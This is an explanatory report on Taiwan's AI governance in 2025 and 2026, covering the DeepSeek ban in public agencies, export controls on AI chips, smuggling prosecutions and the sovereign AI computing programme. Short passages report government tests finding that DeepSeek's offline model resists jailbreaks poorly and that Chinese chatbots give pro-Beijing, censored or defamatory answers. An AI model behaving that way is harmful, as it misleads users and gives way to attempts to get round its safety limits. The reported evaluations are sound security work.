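# Taiwan's AI governance in 2025: the DeepSeek ban, chip export controls, sovereign AI and the AI Basic Act

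## Taiwan's political setting and the ban on DeepSeek in public agencies

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people off the south-eastern coast of China. The People's Republic of China has never ruled the island but claims it as a province, and has not ruled out taking it by force. That claim shapes how Taipei treats Chinese technology, from network equipment to drones.

Taiwan also makes the hardware that modern AI runs on. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including the processors that the American company Nvidia designs for training and running AI models.

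President Lai Ching-te of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) took office in May 2024. Premier Cho Jung-tai leads the cabinet, the Executive Yuan. The parliament, the Legislative Yuan, must approve statutes, and the DPP has had no majority there since 2024. The Chinese Nationalist Party (KMT), which favours closer ties with Beijing, and the smaller Taiwan People's Party can together outvote the DPP. The cabinet can therefore instruct its own agencies at once, but it needs opposition votes to change the law.

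Three bodies under the president and the cabinet appear repeatedly below. The Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) is responsible for government cyber security. The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) oversees research policy and, since 2026, the country's general AI law. The National Security Bureau (NSB) is the main intelligence agency.

In 2025 Taiwan barred its public agencies from using the Chinese AI service DeepSeek, tightened its controls on chip exports and began a public AI computing programme. In December its parliament passed the AI Basic Act. The DeepSeek ban came first, within two weeks of the release of the product that prompted it.

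### The app and the model

DeepSeek is an AI company in the Chinese city of Hangzhou. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Chin reported in *Government agencies banned from using DeepSeek, digital ministry says* that the company claimed to match the leading American systems for a fraction of the investment. At the time, US export controls were keeping the best chips out of China.

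Most people use R1 as a hosted service, through DeepSeek's website or phone app. Whatever they type is sent to the company's servers in China. But R1 is also an open-weight model. DeepSeek published its trained parameters, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can download them and run the model without sending DeepSeek any data.

The distinction matters for judging the ban because it affects which of the usual objections to DeepSeek apply. Data can leak to China only if the user is connected to a server there, but a model acquires much of its political bias in training, so a downloaded copy has that bias too.

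### The orders of January and February 2025

On Friday 31 January, MODA published a notice titled *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk*. The English text was softer than the title, with the ministry "advising" government agencies and critical infrastructure operators to "restrict" their use of DeepSeek products. The Taipei Times (2025) took this to mean that departments could not use the service, while Free Malaysia Today, in *Taiwan bans govt departments from using DeepSeek*, noted that the ministry had said "should not" and had stopped short of a ban. On Monday 3 February, Premier Cho clarified at a cabinet meeting that no government agency could use DeepSeek.

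Both orders applied existing rules, and MODA relied on two documents that the cabinet had already issued. One, a set of guidelines on generative AI, bars officials from giving any such system confidential information, personal data or anything else not cleared for release. Those guidelines apply to ChatGPT as well as DeepSeek, so they do not explain why DeepSeek is banned altogether.

In April 2019, the cabinet adopted its Principles on Restricting the Use of Products That Endanger National Cyber Security, *各機關對危害國家資通安全產品限制使用原則* (2019). They cover any system or service that poses a direct or indirect risk to national cyber security and affects government operations or social stability. Agencies may not buy or use such a product unless their work requires it and no alternative exists.

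The principles provided for an official list of vendors and products, and the cabinet's spokeswoman spoke of compiling one within about three months, according to 黃 (2019), in *政院公布危害資通安全產品使用原則，3 個月內將公布禁用產品清單*. Instead, on 18 December 2020, the cabinet's secretary-general sent agencies a letter forbidding them to buy or use any information technology from mainland Chinese companies, "including software, hardware, and services" in the English wording of Yuan Ze University's *Principles for Restricting the Use of Products That Endanger National Cybersecurity*. As worded, the letter barred officials from using DeepSeek's app from the day it appeared, and the 2025 orders then banned DeepSeek by name.

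MODA's notice covered central and local agencies, public schools, state-owned enterprises, administrative corporations, and venues that public bodies run or contract out. The ministries that supervise critical infrastructure operators and government-funded foundations had to make sure that those organizations complied as well.

MODA cited the transfer of data across the border and the leaks that might follow. Cho also cited possible copyright breaches in how DeepSeek had gathered its training data, bias in that data, and ideological censorship, his spokeswoman told the Taipei Times. His reasons fit the legal basis less well. One can argue that a censored chatbot in government offices endangers social stability, but copyright has nothing to do with cyber security, and the same copyright complaint applies to most large models, including American ones.

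Three users show where the lines fell.

The ban on DeepSeek in public agencies applies to the product, however harmless the information entered into it. A city government clerk may not use the DeepSeek app on an office computer to polish a public notice, even though the text contains nothing secret. The clerk may still use the app at home, on a private phone and for private business.

The ban applies to a public university's laboratory that wants to run R1 on its own machine, even if no data would leave the room, because the university is a public body. The laboratory has to apply for an exception, which must be approved by the university's cyber security officer, then the officer at the Ministry of Education, and then MODA. According to official training slides of November 2025, *資通安全管理法修正重點* (2025), the safer way to proceed is to download the model to a stand-alone computer that holds no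 personal data, and use it offline or on a network separate from the official one. A group that studies Chinese censorship can easily show that no other model will do, but this is harder for a group that only wants a capable free model, since other companies also publish open weights.

A private citizen may use either the app or the download. The government has advised against it and has gone no further.

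### Objections to the ban

The KMT legislator Lee Yen-hsiu complained on 1 February that MODA had not properly explained its decision. Lee argued that the 2019 principles were so broad that the ban could harm academic research and students' learning, and that the government should say exactly what the ban covered. Alex Tsai, a former director of the KMT's policy committee, called the ban "foolish beyond description".

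The cabinet's spokeswoman said that public universities and research institutions could use DeepSeek with approval, and the NSTC's minister, Wu Cheng-wen, advised them to download the model to computers without personal data. This answers the substance of the complaint about research, though it adds some paperwork. Lee's other point remained unanswered for longer. The Taipei Times noted that MODA had given no details of enforcement or of the specific restrictions.

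Supporters of the ban mostly argued that Taiwan is exposed to threats from Beijing. The DPP legislator Wang Ting-yu described DeepSeek as the latest of many Chinese products that the government keeps out of its offices, and Wang's colleague Lin Chun-hsien wanted Taiwan to move faster than other countries because Beijing threatens it more. On 5 February, Isabel Hou, then secretary-general of the Taiwan AI Academy and later deputy minister at MODA, briefed the DPP on how Beijing's censorship spreads abroad through Chinese language models.

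In the Taipei Times, the freelance author Chen Yung-chang noted that South Korean ministries and the Australian government imposed similar bans within days, and called this "definitive proof" that Taiwan had decided correctly. The other bans are good evidence that Taiwan's decision was not unusual, but they don't clarify what it covers.

MODA seems to have wanted more evidence. On 10 February its minister, Yennun Huang, confirmed that the ban would stay but said the ministry would still evaluate DeepSeek, as TVBS News reported in *Taiwan continues ban on DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025). The National Institute of Cyber Security, which was given the task, reported in *DeepSeek AI 離線下載模型資安測試報告* that the downloadable model had weak resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety limits, and was riskier in this respect than the online version. Using the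 offline copy does, however, remove the danger of data reaching China.

### The NSB's inspection of five Chinese apps

On 16 November 2025 the NSB published the results of a broader inspection of five Chinese AI apps, which it had carried out with the Investigation Bureau and the police. Focus Taiwan covered the inspection in *Taiwan warns of biases, data breach in Deepseek, other Chinese AI* (2025).

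The inspectors tested the apps' security against MODA's standard for mobile applications, using 15 indicators in five categories: collection of personal data, excessive permissions, transmission and sharing of data, extraction of system information, and access to biometric data. The Taipei Times reported how many indicators each app violated.

| App | Company | Violations, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
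| Tongyi | Alibaba | 11 |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 10 |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 10 |
| Yiyan | Baidu | 9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 8 |

Common violations included requesting location data, collecting screenshots and device details, and imposing privacy terms that users could not reasonably refuse. DeepSeek had the fewest violations of the five, although it was the only one the government had banned by name.

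The content test used ten indicators from Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Center. The NSB found that the models gave answers that favored Beijing's position on cross-strait relations and the South China Sea, including statements such as "Taiwan is not a country". The models avoided words like "democracy" and "human rights" and would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. They also readily produced inflammatory or defamatory text. The NSB said that under certain circumstances they could run commands on somebody else's computer (remote code execution).

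The published figures are hard to interpret because the NSB gave no scores for ChatGPT, Gemini or any other non-Chinese app for comparison, and many ordinary apps also ask for a user's location. It gave a total for each app without a breakdown by indicator. For the content test, it gave examples but not the number of prompts or the share of answers that failed. It also did not specify under what conditions a model would execute code.

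Outside evaluations fill part of the gap. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, tested five Chinese chatbots, four of them from companies on the NSB's list, with false claims favoured by Beijing. The chatbots failed to give accurate information 60 per cent of the time, which independently supports the finding of political bias. A US government evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, made the missing comparison with American models and rated DeepSeek's as less secure. The app scores still list faults without a benchmark, and they do not apply to a laboratory that runs a downloaded model offline.

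The inspection also exposed confusion over what the government had banned. On 17 November the Taipei Times wrote that no public-sector ban applied to the other four apps. On 20 November Isabel Hou, by now deputy minister, told a parliamentary committee that agencies could not use any AI application developed in China, the Taipei Times reported. The letter of December 2020 probably reconciles the two statements. No order had named Doubao, Tongyi, Yiyan or Yuanbao, but all four are Chinese software, which the letter had barred from government. Some officials had presumably missed this, as the newspaper seems to have done. Asked about a ban for the general public, Hou said it was an option to consider within the government's legal authority.

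### From cabinet order to statute

Until the end of November 2025, the ban was based entirely on administrative orders. The Legislative Yuan, where the opposition had a majority, passed amendments to the Cyber Security Management Act on 29 August, which took effect on 1 December. Four articles of the amended Act, *資通安全管理法* (2025), now contain the ban.

Article 3 defines a product that endangers national cyber security as a system, service or product that MODA has determined to pose a direct or indirect risk to national cyber security, affecting the working of government or the stability of society. On the day of the vote, Kuo and Liu (2025), in *Amended cyber security law tightens supervision, raises breach fines*, described the category as products supplied by "enemy forces" or groups under their control. The enacted Article 3 does not require a link to such forces, so a product from any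 country can qualify if MODA determines that it poses such a risk.

Article 11 bars public agencies from downloading, installing or using such a product, including on devices they issue to staff. Because the ban covers downloading, an agency breaches it by fetching the parameters of an open-weight model in this category, even if the computer never goes online again. The exception follows the 2019 principles and requires an agency to show that it needs the product and has no alternative, obtain approval from two cyber security officers and MODA, and keep the product on a register.

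Article 27 covers critical infrastructure providers, state-owned enterprises, certain foundations and other bodies under government control. The ministry or commission that regulates each field "may" restrict or prohibit the product for these bodies. This rule is looser than before for state-owned enterprises, which the 2019 principles bound directly. A power company now has to stop using DeepSeek only if its supervising ministry decides so.

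Article 28 requires agencies to discipline staff who break the Act, according to how serious the case is. The bodies under Article 27 have to do so only in serious cases. The Act's fines, which run up to NT$10 million, apply to failures such as not reporting a security incident, but none applies to using a banned product.

MODA issued the detailed review rules, *危害國家資通安全產品審查辦法* (2025), on 19 December, effective from 1 December. An agency that suspects a product of endangering national cybersecurity reports it through its superior body. If the brand is Chinese, MODA can skip the technical review and send a warning straight to public agencies. Otherwise, it examines the product's component list, consults experts if necessary, and may call a meeting with the NSB and several ministries. MODA's reporting form, *疑似危害國家資通安全產品情資提報表* (2026), allows 30 working days for a normal case. Agencies that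 receive a warning must search their systems and remove the product immediately, unless they get an exception.

Whether a brand counts as Chinese depends on where the company is registered, not where its factory is. In its explanatory notes, *危害國家資通安全產品審查辦法總說明*, MODA also counts a Chinese company posing as a foreign one, but not a foreign product with parts made in China.

The American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan objected to much of this while the rules were in draft. It wanted 60 days of consultation instead of the one week that MODA allowed, clearer criteria, a hearing for affected companies, notice of the outcome, and at least six months to adjust. MODA replied in *「危害國家資通安全產品審查辦法」草案公開意見徵詢結果* (2025) that it was only writing existing practice into law, that the rules governed the state's internal administration and did not bind private firms, and that ordinary administrative remedies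 remained open. This is fair for Chinese brands, because the prohibition had applied to agencies since 2020. It is less convincing for vendors from elsewhere, because MODA can now exclude them from the whole public sector, and the final rules give them no right to a hearing or even to be told.

There is no public list either. National Yunlin University of Science and Technology, a public university, reproduces the official answer in its guidance, *公務機關環境禁用危害國家資通安全產品* (2026), which says that a list of vendors approved by the ministry would be of limited benefit and that MODA will deal with agencies through coordination between ministries. The university has therefore compiled its own list. The June 2026 version names several dozen brands, including DeepSeek, ByteDance, Huawei and the drone maker DJI. It doesn't name Alibaba, Baidu or Tencent, which make three of the NSB's five apps, and covers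 them only through the words "including but not limited to".

The same guidance leaves it unclear whether a Taiwanese firm may sell a city government a chatbot built on DeepSeek's parameters. It restricts finished products but, for now, not Chinese components. However, contractors who build software for an agency are also asked to check whether the components they download come from a Chinese maker, and to replace those that do.

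A rule based on brand also depends on honest labels. In August 2026 Taiwan's National Audit Office reported that suppliers had delivered Chinese-brand equipment to public bodies under false "made in Taiwan" labels, and warned that the present controls might not be enough to prevent this, according to the Central News Agency (中央社) in *審計部：中國資通產品冒充台製進公部門 政院應改善* (2026). The United States went further on components. In an order published on 19 October 2026, its Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and those that other companies build with its technology, the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒 reported in *美下令聯邦機構全面移除DeepSeek 禁令擴及第三方服務 憂敏感資料流向中國* (2026).

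## Taiwan and the export controls on AI chips

Export controls require sellers to get a government permit before sending goods or technology to certain buyers or countries. They limit which Chinese buyers can get the chips and servers that Taiwan makes. Taiwanese chip and server makers must obey both American and Taiwanese controls, and a permit from one government does not replace a permit from the other.

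### The American and Taiwanese permit systems

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the US export controls. They apply in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, which extends US law to products made abroad using certain American technology, software or equipment. Practically every advanced chip is covered, because chip designers rely on American design software and TSMC's factories use American machines. Since October 2022, BIS has required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips, or servers containing them, to China. It also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies that need a licence for a much wider range of goods. Huawei, the Shenzhen-based telecoms and chip company, has been on the list since 2019.

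Taiwan's own export controls are based on the Foreign Trade Act, which requires a permit to export "strategic high-tech commodities", meaning goods with possible military uses. The International Trade Administration, an agency of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, administers the controls and keeps a list of restricted buyers. Exporters need a licence to deal with anyone on the list, and customs officers inspect shipments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Chinese Taipei*.

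Suppose a Taiwanese firm receives an order for 20 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips from a Huawei subsidiary in Shenzhen. The firm needs a BIS licence both because the chips exceed the performance limit for China and because the buyer belongs to Huawei. BIS would almost certainly refuse. If the subsidiary is on Taiwan's list, the firm also needs a permit from Taiwan's International Trade Administration. It would then need both approvals, the BIS licence to comply with US law and the Taiwanese permit to clear customs.

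If the same order comes from a Chinese company on neither list, the firm still needs the American licence. But Taiwan does not treat an unauthorized export of AI chips to China as a crime, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times, *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). Officials can warn the seller that it may be breaking US rules, but to prosecute, they have to find a breach of some other Taiwanese law. Most of the arguments of 2026 are about this gap.

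### The diffusion rule and the TSMC chips that reached Huawei

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Taiwan was among 18 allies and partners in the top tier, whose buyers could import advanced chips almost freely. The rule capped most other countries' purchases, which would also have limited what Taiwan's server makers could sell them.

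The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May, two days before it was due to take effect. BIS cited complaints that the rule suppressed innovation and hampered diplomacy, according to the law firm O'Melveny. BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule but left it on the books. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies could not be sure which parts still applied until BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026.

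On the day of the withdrawal, BIS also published guidance on Huawei's Ascend AI chips, warning that nobody, American or foreign, may use, sell or finance them without permission (Crowell & Moring, 2025). BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably used American technology without authorization to develop or produce the chips.

TSMC made some of Huawei's AI chips, unknowingly by its own account. It had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, when US rules barred the sales. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B processor and found a TSMC-made chip inside. The chip matched a design that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered from TSMC. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo and notified the US government, while Sophgo denied any link with Huawei. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty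 of $1 billion or more, since US law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions.

A contract manufacturer may not be able to tell from a design file and an order who will use the finished chip. BIS's foundry rule of January 2025 therefore presumes that any advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip, unless BIS trusts the designer or a trusted packaging firm confirms that the chip is too small to qualify. In November 2026 BIS narrowed these exceptions, depending on where the designer or its parent company has its headquarters. A small Chinese designer of harmless chips now has more trouble getting TSMC to make them, but so would a front company like the one suspected in the Huawei case.

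### Taiwan's listing of Huawei and SMIC

On 10 June 2025 Taiwan's International Trade Administration added 601 names to its list of restricted buyers, and its parent ministry announced the change on 15 June. The new entries included Huawei, some of its subsidiaries, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chip maker. The additions brought the list to 10,844 companies, organizations and people, according to WorldECR's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to its export control list* (2025). Officials cited arms proliferation and other national security concerns, Fortune (2025) reported.

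Press accounts differed on what the listing required. AP's *Taiwan adds China's Huawei and SMIC to export control list* (2025) mentioned permits for selling "goods" to the two companies. MLex's *Taiwan includes Huawei, SMIC on strategic high-tech export-control list* (2025) summarized the official statement, which was narrower and required permits only for exporting "controlled items".

The listing changed little in practice. Taiwanese technology companies expected little impact because they had already pulled back from Huawei and SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025). The listing probably mattered more to suppliers of materials and components that use little American technology and so fall outside the US rules. It also marked a political change, because President Lai's government had now itself found that Huawei was helping the Chinese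 military, as Washington had told Taipei for years.

### Washington's decisions on the H20 and H200

While Taiwan was tightening its list, the US government repeatedly changed its rules on what Nvidia could sell to China. Nvidia had designed the H20, a weakened chip, to stay under the American limits. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. In July the administration said it would grant licences after all, and on 31 July Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China, while Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

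On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 per cent share of the proceeds. The H200 has more than six times the processing performance of the H20, by the measure BIS uses. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review.

TSMC makes both chips, so each decision changed demand for Taiwanese production, but Taiwan had no say in any of them. The episode also weakens the claim that American controls are based on a consistent view of the military danger. If the H20 was too dangerous to sell freely in April, it is hard to see how a share of the revenue made a much stronger chip acceptable in December.

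Washington tightened its controls again with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It also addresses data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies, a practice that Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, identified as a main target. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The limit equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

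The Huawei subsidiary in the earlier example could therefore no longer rely on renting a large cluster in Malaysia instead of buying servers. The Taiwanese firm supplying that cluster would have to ask who its customer is renting it to.

### The bargaining over where chips are made

The US government also wanted Taiwan to move more of its chip production to the United States. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion, to $165 billion. In April President Trump announced a 32 per cent tariff on Taiwanese goods, which he set at 20 per cent in August. Most chips were exempt, but a separate national security investigation could still lead to tariffs on them. In August Trump also threatened a tariff of about 100 per cent on chips from companies that were not building in the United States.

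In late September the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed in a television interview that the United States and Taiwan each make half of the chips America needs. He argued that the United States could hardly defend Taiwan if it first had to get nearly all its chips from there. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who led Taiwan's negotiators, replied on 1 October that her team had never discussed such a split and would not agree to one.

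The opposition took the same side. Eric Chu, then chairman of the KMT, warned against undermining Taiwan's "silicon shield", the idea that the world's dependence on Taiwanese chips deters China from attacking and gives others a reason to help if it does. The argument is popular but very hard to test, because nobody outside the two governments knows how much chips matter in Beijing's or Washington's plans. The same dependence gives the United States a strong reason to move production somewhere safer, so such a shield tends to weaken as its value becomes obvious.

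Taiwan has tried to slow that process by keeping its newest technology at home. Under its N-2 rule, a Taiwanese chip maker's overseas plants may use only processes at least two generations behind its most advanced one in Taiwan. When TSMC began mass production of 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2025, its Arizona plant was making 4-nanometre chips, with the 3-nanometre generation in between. The rule does not limit how much production of older chips can move abroad.

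The United States and Taiwan settled the main terms in a memorandum on 15 January 2026 and signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade on 12 February. The United States cut its tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15 per cent, partly in exchange for investment in the US technology industry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Taiwanese companies were to invest $250 billion, and Taiwan's government was to guarantee another $250 billion in credit for their suppliers.

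The memorandum tied relief from any future chip tariff to building plants in the United States. While a company is building a US plant, it may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the tariff. Once the plant is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity.

Lutnick said the aim was to bring 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Cheng called impossible. Both could sign the same agreement because it commits Taiwan to sums of money but does not set a share of production.

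Eight days after the signing, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind Trump's general tariffs did not authorize them. Taiwan had made its promises partly to escape those tariffs. It still kept them, perhaps because the ruling did not affect the threatened tariff on chips, which has a different legal basis and worried Taiwan far more.

### Smuggling cases and Taiwan's plan for wider controls

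The agreement also contains commitments on export controls, and a series of criminal cases in 2026 showed why Washington wanted them. In May, Taiwan made its first known detentions of alleged AI chip smugglers, on a charge of falsifying documents.

On 24 August prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and two people from the American server maker Super Micro, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) gives the number as eight. Prosecutors allege that the group sent 74 servers with B300 chips to China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan. At the usual eight chips per server, the 74 would hold nearly 600 chips, enough for a serious research cluster but a small fraction of what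 a large data centre holds.

According to the prosecutors' document, staff had to visit any customer that bought more than eight high-end servers. The defendants allegedly evaded such checks with false information and fake websites, and some set up a company in Japan. Prosecutors called the Nvidia manager, identified only as Chang, the "key figure" who authorized the release of the chips. If the prosecutors are right, the check failed because it depended on the honesty of the person applying it. They asked for the maximum sentence of five years in prison for four of the defendants. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities, and Super Micro said its own cooperation had led to the arrests of its two former employees.

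In October, New Taipei prosecutors indicted ten more people in a separate case for allegedly reselling military-grade chips from two American companies to Hong Kong for delivery to China (Focus Taiwan, *10 indicted for reselling restricted chips to Hong Kong for China*, 2026).

Charges of falsifying documents fit such cases poorly, since an exporter who fills in the forms truthfully has falsified nothing. The underlying problem is the list of restricted goods. Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act already makes China a restricted destination, but only for 12 kinds of equipment for making chip wafers. The list omits the chips themselves, as the public broadcaster 公視新聞 (2026) explained in *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國*.

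Bloomberg reported in June that Taipei was considering limits on sales of powerful AI chips to all customers in China. That month the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told legislators that the ministry had begun amending the relevant laws but needed agreement from other departments, including the NSTC and the finance ministry (TechNews, *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴，經長：已著手修法會盡快處理*, 2026). In October Kung confirmed a plan to add AI servers and advanced chips to the controlled goods. Smugglers would then face up to five years in prison, a fine of about $92,500, or both. Kung gave no starting date (自由時報, *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責*, 2026). The ministry also plans to align Taiwan's rules with the American foreign direct product rule (Chuang, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, 2026).

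Participants at a parliamentary hearing on 2 November disagreed about the legal route. Some legislators want a new Article 13-2 that would name specific chips, materials and equipment, raise the penalties, ban rerouting through third countries, and require confiscation of illegal profits. Lin Ching-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, argued that the ministry could close the gap in the list by issuing a notice under the existing Article 13.

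Lin's approach would appeal to a cabinet without a majority because a notice needs no opposition votes. A notice is also easier to update as chips improve. But it can only extend the present penalties to more goods, and parliament would have to approve heavier penalties.

On 4 December Nvidia disclosed that it was re-evaluating some shipments of controlled products in Taiwan and that a board investigation was examining whether anyone had broken export rules. Two days later the economy ministry said that it was working with the United States to investigate diverted servers and was discussing wider controls with companies (Stan, 2026, *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*). Those controls were still under study. The ministry had held 18 sessions during the year to remind businesses of the rules.

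### The case for and against, and China's response

Supporters of stricter Taiwanese controls argue first that the controls would help protect Taiwan. American officials restrict AI chips to keep China's armed forces from using them to gain an advantage, and Taiwan is where those forces are most likely to be used. Supporters also argue that Taiwan owes stricter controls to the United States, which supplies it with arms, and that Taiwanese companies could lose access to American technology if Taiwan became known as a smuggling route.

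Industry worries about lost sales. *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制 伺服器供應鏈啟動合規評估* (蕃新聞, 2026) reported that Gigabyte had put some server orders for South-East Asia on hold while it waited for export licences. The region accounts for 20 to 25 per cent of its server business. Larger manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta were still working out the effect on deliveries. But these costs come from the American rule of November. A Taiwanese ban on sales to China would cost honest exporters much less, as long as it covered only what Washington already forbids. It would mainly let Taiwanese prosecutors bring smuggling charges.

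The more serious objection is that Taiwan would depend on Washington. If Taiwan copies American lists automatically, it also copies every reversal like the one on the H20. A Taiwan-based researcher proposed a middle course in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026). The researcher said Taiwan should review the companies that Washington listed before 2022 to find gaps in its own list, and judge each company for itself. Bloomberg's sources said Taipei had agreed to follow the American approach in general but had not decided how far to go.

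Taiwan's leaders have also been uneasy about using chips as a weapon. In 2025 the government restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over the location of its representative office there, but reversed the decision two days later. The foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said afterwards that Taiwan did not want to weaponize semiconductors, though it would respond if others harmed its interests.

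China has responded with criticism and restrictions of its own. After the Huawei listing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused Lai's party of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US". In July 2025 China's commerce ministry put eight Taiwanese companies and institutes, most linked to defence, on its export control list. In April 2026 China introduced rules against foreign sanctions that apply beyond its borders. Wu Chia-hsun of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank, warned that a company obeying American or Taiwanese controls could now break Chinese law, and that Taiwanese engineers stationed in cities such as Shanghai might be prosecuted or barred from leaving the country.

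## Sovereign AI: public computing, local data and electricity

The AI chips that Taiwan makes belong to the companies that order them. Nvidia sells its processors mainly to American cloud companies. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta build the chips into servers and export most of them. A university in Taipei that wants to train a model therefore has to buy or rent chips at the world price. MODA wrote in February 2026 that very few Taiwanese firms could afford to build enough computing power on their own.

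Sovereign AI means AI built on computing power, data and models that a country controls itself. Taiwan has a particular reason to want its own data and models. Its people write Chinese in traditional characters, while China uses simplified ones and produces far more text. Software can convert the characters, but the converted text keeps its original vocabulary and assumptions. The word 質量, for example, means "quality" in China and "mass" in Taiwan.

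In October 2023 Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, put a small language model online. Users found that it named Xi Jinping as the national leader and gave China's national day, 1 October, as Taiwan's. The developers had built the model in Taiwan on an American base but fine-tuned it partly on data from China, converted to traditional characters. They withdrew it within days. Taiwan's National Security Bureau later found similar bias in Chinese apps, but banning those apps would not have prevented this mistake.

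### The ten AI projects

In mid-2025 the cabinet announced ten AI infrastructure projects, named after the ten construction projects of the 1970s that built Taiwan's motorways and developed its heavy industry. The National Development Council (NDC), the cabinet's planning agency, coordinates them. The projects cover applications, new technologies and infrastructure, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

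The applications are a software platform industry, AI for a million businesses, and "smart living" services for the public. The technologies are robots, quantum computing and silicon photonics, which uses light to move data between chips. The infrastructure projects cover sovereign AI and computing power, government data, training for AI workers, and a fairer spread of development across the regions. The NSTC leads the public computing work. Yennun Huang, then MODA's minister, told legislators in June 2025 that the ministry would lead the software platform and government data projects and help with six others.

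The NDC wants NT$7 trillion (about US$223 billion) in output, 180,000 well-paid jobs and a place among the world's top 14 in AI capability by 2028, Taiwan News reported. By 2040, it wants more than NT$15 trillion in output and 500,000 jobs, and it hopes to rank in the top five.

The output targets are a poor test of the programme, because Taiwan's booming chip and server exports could bring output to NT$7 trillion even if no new public computers were built. The economy grew 14.15 per cent in the first half of 2026, and President Lai credited much of that growth to demand for AI hardware.

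The funding is harder to trace than the targets, partly because much of it is still only proposed. The draft budget for 2026 set aside more than NT$30 billion for AI, according to a Nikkei Asia report repeated in 3DTested's *taiwan announces 3bn spend on ai island ambitions*. The legislature did not pass the budget until 14 August 2026, after a record delay of 266 days, according to Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes 2026 budget after record delay, drone budget intact* (2026). It cut total spending by 1.689 per cent, which the cabinet called "irrational" and the KMT's caucus leader called a gesture of "great goodwill", according to Focus Taiwan's *KMT, Cabinet trade barbs over cuts to central government budget* (2026). That figure covers the whole budget and does not show how much of the AI funding was kept.

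The cabinet has proposed NT$40.6 billion for the ten projects for 2027, according to 陳 (2026) in *賴清德拍板明年普發1萬元 總預算3.9兆「AI紅利全民共享」*. The legislature sent that budget to committee only in late October, according to the financial news site Anue.

MODA said in 2025 that it would seek NT$16 billion over four years for its share of the work. A separate plan for southern Taiwan would provide more than NT$36 billion over five years for computing centres. The Liberty Times reported that the government has called for more than NT$100 billion in venture capital for AI companies. Some accounts describe the NT$100 billion as the cost of the whole programme, which is hard to reconcile with budgets that would use about 70 per cent of that amount in two years.

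### The computing centres

The National Center for High-performance Computing (NCHC), a public research institute under the NSTC, runs the national supercomputers. Its 2018 machine, Taiwania 2, used about 2,000 Nvidia chips. Its newest machine, Nano4, is in the cloud computing centre that President Lai opened in Tainan on 12 December 2025. Foxconn is building the largest private centre, in the southern port of Kaohsiung.

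| Centre | Owner | Chips | Power | Planned date | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan cloud centre, with Nano4 | NCHC | Nvidia H200 and GB200 | 15 MW | 2025 | Open since December 2025 |
| Shalun hub, Tainan | NCHC, with space for companies | Not announced | 120 MW | 2029 | Planned |
| Kaohsiung centre, first phase | Foxconn's subsidiary Visionbay.ai | About 10,000 Nvidia GB300 | 27 MW | First half of 2026 | Delayed, now due by 2027 |
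| Visionbay.ai cluster | Visionbay.ai | Nvidia B300 | 5 MW | 2026 | In commercial use since July 2026 |

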